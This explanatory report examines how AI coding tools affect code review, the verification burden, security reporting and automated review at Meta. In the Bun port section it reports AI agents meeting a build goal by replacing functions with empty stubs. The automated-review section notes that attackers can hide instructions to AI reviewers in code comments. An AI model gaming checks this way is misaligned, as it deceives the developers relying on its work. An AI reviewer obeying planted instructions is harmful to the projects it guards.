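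GitClear has since compared individual developers and reports that heavy AI users produce 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users and 9 times as much churn. Their churn relative to output therefore ranges from slightly below that of non-users to more than double. Harding (2026), GitClear's chief executive, warns in *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* that heavy users are more often senior engineers or people at start-ups. This may explain some of their extra output, which would make the AI tools less impressive, but it may equally explain some of their extra churn.

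### Whether warnings predict failures

None of these studies connected warnings or complexity scores to outages, lost data or user complaints. Rahman and colleagues review earlier research which found that measures of past rewriting predict defects better than measures of the code's structure. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study of the same projects, found that a file's recent history predicted when developers would next modify it better than its authorship did.

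Many warnings are about things that would never make a program fail. He et al. sorted a sample of warnings from projects that adopted Cursor. After adoption, new warnings about naming conventions rose by 21 a month in the average project, while warnings about logic errors and security rose by about 2 each. The sample had no comparison group, but it suggests that a 30% rise in warnings does not mean 30% more failures.

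There is better evidence that complexity scores measure the effort of upkeep, since He and colleagues found that projects added less code after their scores rose. But the scores were designed for human-written code and may not reflect how hard a codebase is for an agent to change. Borg and colleagues measured upkeep more directly in their handover trial by timing the next developer's work on the code.

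Some warnings identify real failures. Firecrawl's undefined value was one of 23,856 cases of undefined names that Liu and colleagues found, and these made up 82% of all the correctness problems. A static-analysis tool can find such a fault in seconds, before anyone merges it and without taking a reviewer's time. Firecrawl's users were exposed to theirs for 42 days.

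## What developers report in surveys

Surveys are a good way to find out where developers feel the burden of checking. A reviewer can say, for example, whether she read a change as carefully as she wanted to before approving it, which GitHub doesn't record. Surveys don't measure speed well, because developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. They can't measure defect rates either, since developers can't report faults they missed.

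### Reviewers at Microsoft

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is a study of reviewers at Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. The team interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, then emailed a survey to 28,130 randomly selected people who had recently commented on code. Between 29 July and 21 August 2026, they received 2,590 usable responses, a rate of 9%, or 6% counting only finished surveys.

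Each person saw only some of the questions. The researchers asked 825 people how keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had changed since authors began using AI to write code. Of these, 56% said it had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Between 242 and 317 people answered each of the other before-and-after questions, so those results are based on far fewer responses than the total suggests.

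| What reviewers experienced | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| A change was too large or touched too many files | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| They spent extra time working out a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
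| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The code ignored the project's conventions | 33% | 34% |
| The same mistakes appeared in many pull requests | 24% | 32% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The remaining respondents noticed no change. All the differences are statistically significant except those for testing and conventions.

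The answers on thoroughness add something that code records lack, because many reviewers say that they now read less carefully than they would like.

The result on subtly incorrect code is harder to interpret. A reviewer who handles twice as many pull requests will probably see more of it even if the share of faulty changes stays the same, and she may also have become better at spotting it. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after merging it.

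#### Better descriptions, less help from authors

Nearly half the respondents said pull request descriptions lacked context less often than before. Interviewees were more critical, complaining that AI-written descriptions often left out the reason for a change and that AI-written tests could be empty or too closely fitted to the code. One suggested that AI had increased the number of pull requests that had descriptions and tests at all, which may explain why the survey found no deterioration.

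The written description improved, but the author became less useful as a source of information. One interviewee said that when he asked authors why they had not done something differently, they told him the AI had written it that way and they had left it. Another described coaching an author's agent through review comments while the author only passed messages along. Reviewers also used to read less closely when a colleague usually wrote sound code. One interviewee said this no longer works because she can't tell how much of the code her colleague has looked at.

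Interviewees saw more repeated mistakes and less respect for their time, but survey respondents reported both problems less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads run into careless authors more often. Many interviewees also worked on old code, where they found AI less accurate.

#### What reviewers now look for

Of 322 respondents, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards broader matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this, because automated tools had already dealt with small problems. But 56% of respondents said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem, and 44% said authors discussed designs with them less in advance, while 20% disagreed. So reviewers may first judge the design after the code is finished, when rejecting it wastes more work.

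Reviews also left 56% of respondents feeling more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. Some 62% said reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author. Respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed).

Respondents also reported which remedies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. About two thirds of those who had seen a team expect authors to review their own changes before submitting them put this practice in their top two. About a third of those who had seen a team assign more people or hours to review put that remedy in their top two. These are opinions, and the study did not test whether any remedy reduced faults or delays.

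The percentages describe only the people who answered, all at one large company that encourages its staff to experiment with AI. The response rate was low, and overloaded reviewers may have been especially keen to answer a survey about reviewing, or too busy to do so. The results could therefore overstate or understate how common overload is.

### Surveys with a sponsor

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. In the survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More respondents said review cycles had slowed since their organizations adopted AI (38%) than said they had sped up (25%).

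CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored LeadDev's survey. Undo, which sells tools that help find the causes of software failures, commissioned a survey that placed the main bottleneck in debugging, understanding and maintaining code, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Each survey thus found the worst problem in the area where its sponsor sells a remedy. LeadDev's result is still plausible, because the Microsoft survey and the records from 655 firms also show pressure on review.

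In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. A company that requires human approval for every change may therefore get much less checking than its rule implies.

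Only 22% said their organization tracked defects that reached production, the live system that customers use. Most of the others would have had to rely on impressions if asked whether AI had increased such defects.

### Trust that depends on checking

The 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, drew 49,009 responses. ADTmag (2026) reports that 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. When asked about their frustrations with AI, 66% cited solutions that were "almost right", and 45.2% cited the extra time it takes to debug AI-generated code.

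The 45.2% figure does not show that AI-generated code takes longer to debug on average. Respondents chose from a list of problems, so those who found debugging quicker could not say so. The figure also does not measure how much time respondents lost.

The 2026 survey had 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 covered trust in AI output:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
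| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) adds up the four answers that express some trust in AI and reports a rise from 31% to more than 87% in a year. (The company has published slightly different figures for 2025, including 29%.) But the comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. A developer who distrusts AI and checks everything could honestly have answered "distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026.

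Developers' most common answer is that they trust AI if its output is easy to check, which resembles the argument for relying on human approval wherever people can verify results. This answer does not show how much of their work meets that condition. Developers seem more cautious where mistakes reach customers. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 61% use AI for debugging when they develop with it, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. The announcement has no new figure on whether debugging AI-generated code takes longer.

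Stack Overflow's survey results may not be representative, even though its samples are large. Our World in Data, which republishes some of the figures, points out that respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

### DORA's estimates of speed and stability

Managers often cite DORA, a research group at Google, for the claim that AI makes software delivery less stable. The claim comes from a survey rather than a direct measurement of failures. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) explains how the group builds its measures.

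DORA calculates scores for throughput and stability from respondents' estimates about the main application they work on. The throughput score combines how long a change takes to reach customers, how often the team releases changes, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. The stability score combines what percentage of releases cause failures that need a quick repair or a reversal, and how many releases in the past six months were unplanned fixes for bugs that users could see.

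DORA then uses a statistical model to relate the scores to how much respondents use AI. For its 2025 estimates, DORA compares two people who share "the same traits, environment, and processes" but differ in AI adoption, and predicts what the heavier user will report (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). The comparison can adjust only for differences that the survey covers. If teams with careless habits adopt AI sooner, for example, AI could appear to cause their failures. People who like AI may also rate their own effectiveness more favorably.

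Google Cloud's 2024 DORA report associates greater AI adoption with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. The stability figure is a change in a combined score, not a 7.2% increase in failed releases. Respondents viewed the code itself more favourably. The report associates a 25% increase in AI adoption with a 3.4% improvement in code quality and a 3.1% increase in code review speed. Developers may have liked their code while their teams released it in larger and riskier batches, or they may have misjudged its quality.

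The 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents. Google Cloud reports that greater AI adoption was associated this time with higher throughput, but still with lower stability. DORA attributes the reversal in throughput to people and teams learning where AI is useful. Better tools or a different mix of respondents could also explain it.

The size of the change from 2024 to 2025 is unclear because DORA switched from reporting effects in percentages to reporting them in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary. An effect of 0.1 means that a person whose AI adoption is one standard deviation higher reports an outcome one tenth of a standard deviation higher. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) estimates all effects at below about 0.2. The estimate for instability was larger than the one for throughput, but both were small compared with ordinary differences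 between teams.

DORA published another report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, followed by a rise. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), says that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in DORA's model. It also cites the report for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. If both figures covered the same incidents, pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but company records show large increases. The two figures probably come from different groups or methods, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how much AI raises failure rates.

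### How much people think they gain

Estimates of time saved can change a lot from one survey to the next. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers an annual survey by Atlassian, which sells software for managing development work. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI tools improved over that period, so their real benefit probably did not collapse. Developers may have raised their expectations or started to count the time they spend correcting AI output, or the survey may have reached different people.

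Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, and distinguished the speed of their work from its value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may hardly matter to her project. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The medians for value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

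In one series of questions, respondents put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times its value without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times a year later. METR considers averages this high plausible but gives several reasons to suspect that they are exaggerated:

- Participants in its first trial had overestimated their speed with AI.
- Two of the questions about value should have produced roughly the same answer but did not.
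- METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also have overcorrected.
- Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The sample was also far from random. METR recruited largely through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so a sample with too many heavy users would raise the median reported gain.

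METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This suggests they value the tools, but METR treats it as weak evidence of productivity, partly because the employer receives most of the benefit of an employee's extra output. A developer might also pay to avoid tedious typing even if checking the AI's code took just as long.

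## Reports from single projects and incidents

Developers sometimes publish accounts of how they checked particular pieces of work on their own projects. Surveys and company records reveal little of this detail because they average over thousands of people. But the developers' accounts can't show how often things go well or badly, because people are more likely to write about a major success or a crisis than about routine work. If ten people try to rewrite a program with AI and only the one who succeeds writes about it, readers won't learn about the nine failures.

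### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. His team kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by memory that the code had released too early, twice or never. The Rust language prevents the first two mistakes in most code before the program can run and releases most memory automatically.

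In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product.

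He asked for a close translation rather than a redesign, so the right behaviour was almost always whatever the Zig version did. This gave him a test oracle for the whole program. Bun also had a large test suite in TypeScript, which works whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests that make nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results.

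The work went through four stages:

- Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, and he tried it on three of the 1,448 files.
- For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust code and two others looked for faults. The reviewing copies saw only the code change, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
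- The first full attempt to build the program produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed.
- The agents then worked through the failing tests. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May, the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

The AI reviewers caught some faults that neither the language nor a quick reading would have revealed. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time.

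The agents also took shortcuts when Sumner told them to get the code to build. Some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones, which build without errors but do nothing. He changed the instructions, and the agents stopped doing this a few hours later.

The merged change added more than a million lines. Sumner read a lot of it alongside the Zig original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, but he doesn't claim to have read it all. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were actually running and tried the program himself. He monitored the agents for most of the 11 days but doesn't give a total for his hours. That is a small verification burden for a change of this size, and it was possible because the team had already built the tests for other reasons.

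### Faults that Bun's tests missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the port. The team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

Programmers often add assertions, which stop a program if a condition that should be true is false. In Bun's Zig code, assertions always ran. The Rust equivalent that Claude chose runs only in debug builds, not in the version that users get. One assertion also registered a file so that a web page would reload when the file changed. The users' version omitted that step, which broke reloading in some projects.

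In another case, Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the original allowed up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The lower limit also exposed a mistake that the port had copied from the Zig code. Comparing a port with the old program can't reveal this kind of mistake.

Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. In one test that ran the same task 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. By these counts, the port fixed far more bugs than it introduced, but the 19 new bugs are only those that people had noticed in eight weeks.

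At that point, the Rust version of Bun was available only as a preview, with no numbered release, but Claude Code had included it since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. Millions of devices were therefore running the new code, although Claude Code, as a single application, probably uses only some of Bun's features.

Checking continued after the merge. The team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and set up a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, the program had led to about 15 fixes, which people reviewed. The 11 days cover only the time it took to pass the tests, so they understate the total effort spent on checking.

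### Rust versions of Git and curl

Chacon reports in *Grit* that agents ported Git, the version control program that most repositories use, to Rust, and that the port passes Git's entire test suite. Chacon wanted a library that other programs could build on. The tests come from a program with a different structure, so passing them is good evidence that the port behaves like Git but weaker evidence that the library is well designed.

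Two Rust versions of curl, software that transfers data over the internet, appeared in autumn 2026. Curl's developers estimate that 30 billion copies are in use. The makers of one Rust version said they had spent $8,600 on it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, argues on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that this was possible because curl's documentation and thousands of tests gave the AI agents "a perfect specification".

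AI agents took about three weeks to translate curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. In that time, curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs that remain in the copies. Curl's test suite can check whether a copy matches the original on a given day, but whether the copy is worth keeping depends on someone continuing to maintain it.

### How curl's reports changed

Until January 2026, the curl project had a bug bounty that paid people who reported real security flaws. AI tools made it easy to submit convincing reports of flaws that did not exist, and a maintainer had to investigate each report to find out whether the flaw was real.

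According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first made reporters state on the submission form whether they had used AI, but after the first few reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming some of them in public helped a little. The project then ended the bounty because it was receiving too much "slop", or careless AI output. It still accepted reports but no longer paid for them (daniel.haxx.se, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

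Stenberg writes that the slop has practically disappeared since spring 2026. The end of the bounty removed one reason to send it, but AI also got better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Both changes happened at about the same time, so curl's experience can't show how much each contributed to the decline.

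The maintainers' workload did not fall. Curl received hundreds of reports within a few months, every one of them involving AI, and Stenberg considers this flood of mostly accurate reports a harder problem than the slop. Maintainers can close a false report once they have refuted it. When a report is true, they have to:

- reproduce the problem;
- judge whether an attacker could use it;
- find out which versions have it;
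- write and review a fix, with a test;
- publish an advisory that tells users what to do.

AI has made some of this easier. Reports now often include a small program that triggers the problem, which used to be difficult to write. Many also suggest a fix, though a person usually has to rework it. But the reports are very long, and AI is still poor at telling a security flaw from an ordinary bug.

The maintainers can't simply ignore minor flaws. If they refuse to register a real one in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will register it.

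In July 2026, curl stopped accepting security reports for a month. The maintainers felt immediate relief and went back to reviewing waiting pull requests, so the reports had been taking time from ordinary code review. Since 26 October, the project has handled all but the most serious flaws in public, hoping that more people will help. Stenberg concedes that the change doesn't reduce the work per report and that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw.

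#### Forty-five reports in one email

Curl's maintainers also signed up for OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's AI searches open-source projects for security flaws. On 5 November, it sent them 45 reports at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post on daniel.haxx.se, gives their verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
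| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report in the last row had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something real, so few were false in the way slop was. Only five concerned security, though, and no user had ever run into the problems they described. The team spent several days of hard work reaching these verdicts, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a security flaw, so it might have accepted more of the reports a year earlier.

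The same service can also find serious flaws. In September, an Anthropic researcher used it to find one of the worst flaws in curl in years. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and released the next version two weeks early. Because serious finds like this are mixed in with trivial ones, somebody has to read every report.

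### Anthropic's ledger of flaws

Curl is one of hundreds of projects to receive such reports. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic publishes totals on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger, but withholds most details until maintainers have had time to respond.

On 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard showed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic describes this human review as the step that limits the pace of the process.

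VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, counted the ledger entries itself. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that it found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Together, these nearly match the dashboard's total for reported flaws, but the two sources disagree about how many maintainers have fixed:

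| | Anthropic's dashboard | VulnCheck's count of the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers by November | 5,087 | 5,083 |
| Fixed by early September | 421 | 202 |
| Fixed by November | 629 | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months. The dashboard's count rose by 208. The ledger may lag because it hides details until a waiting period ends, but the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) don't establish whether this explains the difference. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had already pointed out the mismatch in September.

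VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, which makes the result look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. Maintainers had fixed 4% of reported flaws by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's. Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's figures from May, when maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By Anthropic's count, the share has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

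Neither source measures the hours maintainers spent. Some of the unfixed flaws are recent, some may not matter, and some maintainers may have fixed the code without telling Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the public figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

The 94.2% includes real bugs that had already been reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. By a similar standard, 91% of curl's 45 reports were right, but the maintainers considered only 11% to be security flaws. The AI also tends to exaggerate how serious a flaw is. Among findings in the ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer with 50 unread reports therefore can't rely on the AI's ratings to decide which to open first.

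Anthropic has started sending many findings directly to maintainers to get around the shortage of reviewers. By November, it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without a check by an outside firm. The total had been higher in October, before Anthropic removed many reports that duplicated others it had sent. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but the work of sorting them still moved from firms paid by Anthropic to maintainers, who are often volunteers.

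### Why the ports were easier to check

Curl appears on both sides of this comparison, which helps to separate the effect of the kind of task from that of the project's quality. Anyone can check whether a Rust copy of curl works by comparing it with the original. But a security report may mean that curl itself is wrong, so its current behaviour can't serve as the oracle. Someone has to decide what the program should do when, for example, a web address ends in two dots.

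The ports also had a settled specification, which was to behave like the old program. The line between a bug and a security flaw is much less clear. Curl's maintainers draw it using written guidelines and past cases, and they have been moving it as more reports come in. For most of the 45 reports, they agreed with the AI that the code had a problem but disagreed about whether it was a security flaw.

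Sumner's team chose to do the port and had to fix whatever it broke, so he had good reason to stop the agents and change their instructions when the work was poor. He could also drop the project if the early results were bad. With security reports, one party can generate thousands of findings that others have to confirm and fix. Curl's maintainers, however, volunteered for Anthropic's service, and Stenberg says they may reconsider if the findings stay this trivial.

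The companies that use curl have shown little interest in sharing the work. Curl's developers kept supporting their paying customers during the July break, so a worried company could have bought a support contract, but none did.

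## Automated review as a way to cut the cost of checking

If AI writes code faster than people can read it, AI could also do some of the reviewing. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. He thinks agents can already find defects, enforce conventions and explain code at lower cost than colleagues can. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and he expects the benefit of those hours to shrink as agents catch more defects. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

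He also argues that human review of AI-written code gives false comfort, because reviewers approve changes that look right and pass their tests when real scrutiny would take too much effort. This fits the silent approvals at the company with the doubling mandate, and the Microsoft reviewers' reports that they read less thoroughly than they wanted to.

However, careless human review doesn't show that agents review well. Much of Monperrus's evidence for agents' ability is their success on SWE-bench tasks, where audits found that many solutions that passed the tests were wrong. His conclusion also depends on whether agents detect more defects than people and whether models share blind spots, both of which he lists as questions for future research.

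Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP, a software security organization, and Debian, which makes an operating system, require human review of every pull request. However, the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents forbid human review.

People who want to keep human review often argue that somebody should be accountable for a change that does harm. Monperrus replies that automated tests already block releases without a named person behind each verdict. The comparison is imperfect because a test applies a rule that somebody wrote, while an AI reviewer itself decides what counts as a problem. An attacker can also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a comment or other text in the code. Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this.

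Review also keeps people informed. One Microsoft developer who had built a review agent didn't want it to run unattended, because reading changes was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

### How Meta merges changes without a human reviewer

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that automates review of changes Meta considers low-risk, and the pressure that led to it. In one year, the number of lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as many lines. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

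Many of the changes that RADAR handles come from RACER, a Meta tool that does routine coding jobs from prepared prompts called runbooks. Suppose a runbook tells RACER to delete unused code. Each change it produces goes through five steps:

1. **Eligibility.** In the past 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents (failures in live systems) and had few reverts or rejections. It also has a daily limit. The change must not touch certain kinds of code, such as open-source code or code subject to financial-reporting rules.
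2. **Risk score.** A machine learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. A change from a trusted runbook must be among the safest 50% of changes, and one from any other runbook among the safest 20%.
3. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and looks for signs of safety, such as the removal of unused code, and signs of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole. It approves the change only if every edit falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
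4. **Automatic checks.** The change must pass checks such as the project's tests.
5. **Merging.** RADAR merges the change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails a step goes to a human reviewer. Mechanical edits that follow a fixed recipe skip the risk score and the AI review once Meta has approved the recipe. For code that people submit, only the safest 5% of changes qualify by default. The author may merge a qualifying change immediately and get a human review afterwards, but RADAR waives that review if the change passes a further check.

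By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. The revert rate was a third of that for other changes, and the incident rate was a fiftieth. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% shorter than with human reviewers. (The paper also reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a fall of 100% would already bring it to zero.)

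### What the revert and incident rates can show

These ratios don't show that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because RADAR handles only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. That selection can have a large effect on the ratios.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a month. Half are routine, and 0.1% of these (5 changes) would cause an incident if nobody reviewed them. The other half are complicated, and 10% of these (500 changes) would cause an incident if nobody reviewed them. Human reviewers get half of the faulty changes fixed before merging. The company now sends the routine changes to an automated reviewer that approves everything, and people review the rest.

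| | Changes | Faulty before review | Incidents after review | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | 5,000 | 5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Human reviewers | 5,000 | 500 | 250 | 5% |

The automated reviewer's incident rate is one-fiftieth that of the human reviewers, although it caught no faults and they caught 250. If people had also reviewed the routine changes, the company would have had two or three fewer incidents.

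Selection would also explain why RADAR's advantage is much larger for incidents than for reverts. Meta designed the risk score mainly to predict incidents, and it excludes any runbook that has recently caused one.

The revert rate is also lower than it would be for merged changes alone, because Adams and colleagues divide by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. If all the reverts came from changes that RADAR merged, the revert rate for those changes would be slightly more than half that of other changes, instead of a third.

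Even so, the results give Meta some reason to skip human review for these changes. If few of them cause incidents, human review can prevent only a few. Experts at Meta examined every incident, and a footnote seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Meta also raised the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% and reports no loss of safety, although it gives no figures from before it raised the limit. The paper does not measure how easy the merged code is to maintain.

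Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or human review, and that other differences between the changes may therefore explain the results.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Researchers can test an AI reviewer on code with known bugs. OpenAI did this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize ChatGPT's code. Part of the training used bugs that people had inserted for it to find. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People who worked with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than it made alone.

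Newer tests use bugs from real projects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before merging, and people found the rest afterwards. An AI agent received the project as it was at the time, without being told that there was a bug, and listed the problems it found in order of severity.

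The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, had caught 47.7%, so results from older models soon go out of date.

Agents did up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from a large company's private code. A reviewer could see the bug from the changed lines alone in 23% of those cases, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs.

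Most misses were failures of judgement. Across the agents, 95.6% of runs opened the file with the bug, but only 56.2% correctly identified the bug. In one case, the code did not do what was described in both a code comment and the pull request description, but every model approved it. Running the code accounted for only 8% of the agents' steps.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. This figure depends on how they built the test. People had caught all the bugs in one half and none in the other, so the agent could add only the 64.2% it caught in the second half. The test doesn't include bugs that nobody ever found.

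Results were much lower in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), where the best systems caught about a third of the known defects. Two of the three systems could not run code or use other tools, which may explain part of the difference. The third, Google's Gemini Code Assist, made comments that were useful 78.0% of the time but caught only 8.1% of the defects. A tool can therefore seem reliable to people who read its comments even though it misses most defects.

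### False alarms and ignored suggestions

The 71.9% catch rate also doesn't measure how much an AI reviewer gives people to read. The Claude Opus 5 agent listed about six findings per change, and Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The others might have been real problems or false alarms.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from human reviewers.

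This doesn't mean that the other 83.4% of AI suggestions were wrong. The researchers examined 383 rejected suggestions that somebody had answered:

| Reason for not adopting the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| It was incorrect or would break the code | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| It was unnecessary, or the code already dealt with the problem | 16.4% |
| The developer said the problem was fixed, but no matching change exists | 11.2% |
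| The developer preferred another approach | 10.2% |

In most of the remaining cases, the developer put the work off. At least a quarter of these suggestions therefore pointed to something developers thought worth fixing. But more than 85% of the conversations AI reviewers started ended after the first comment, so the suggestions developers answered may not be typical.

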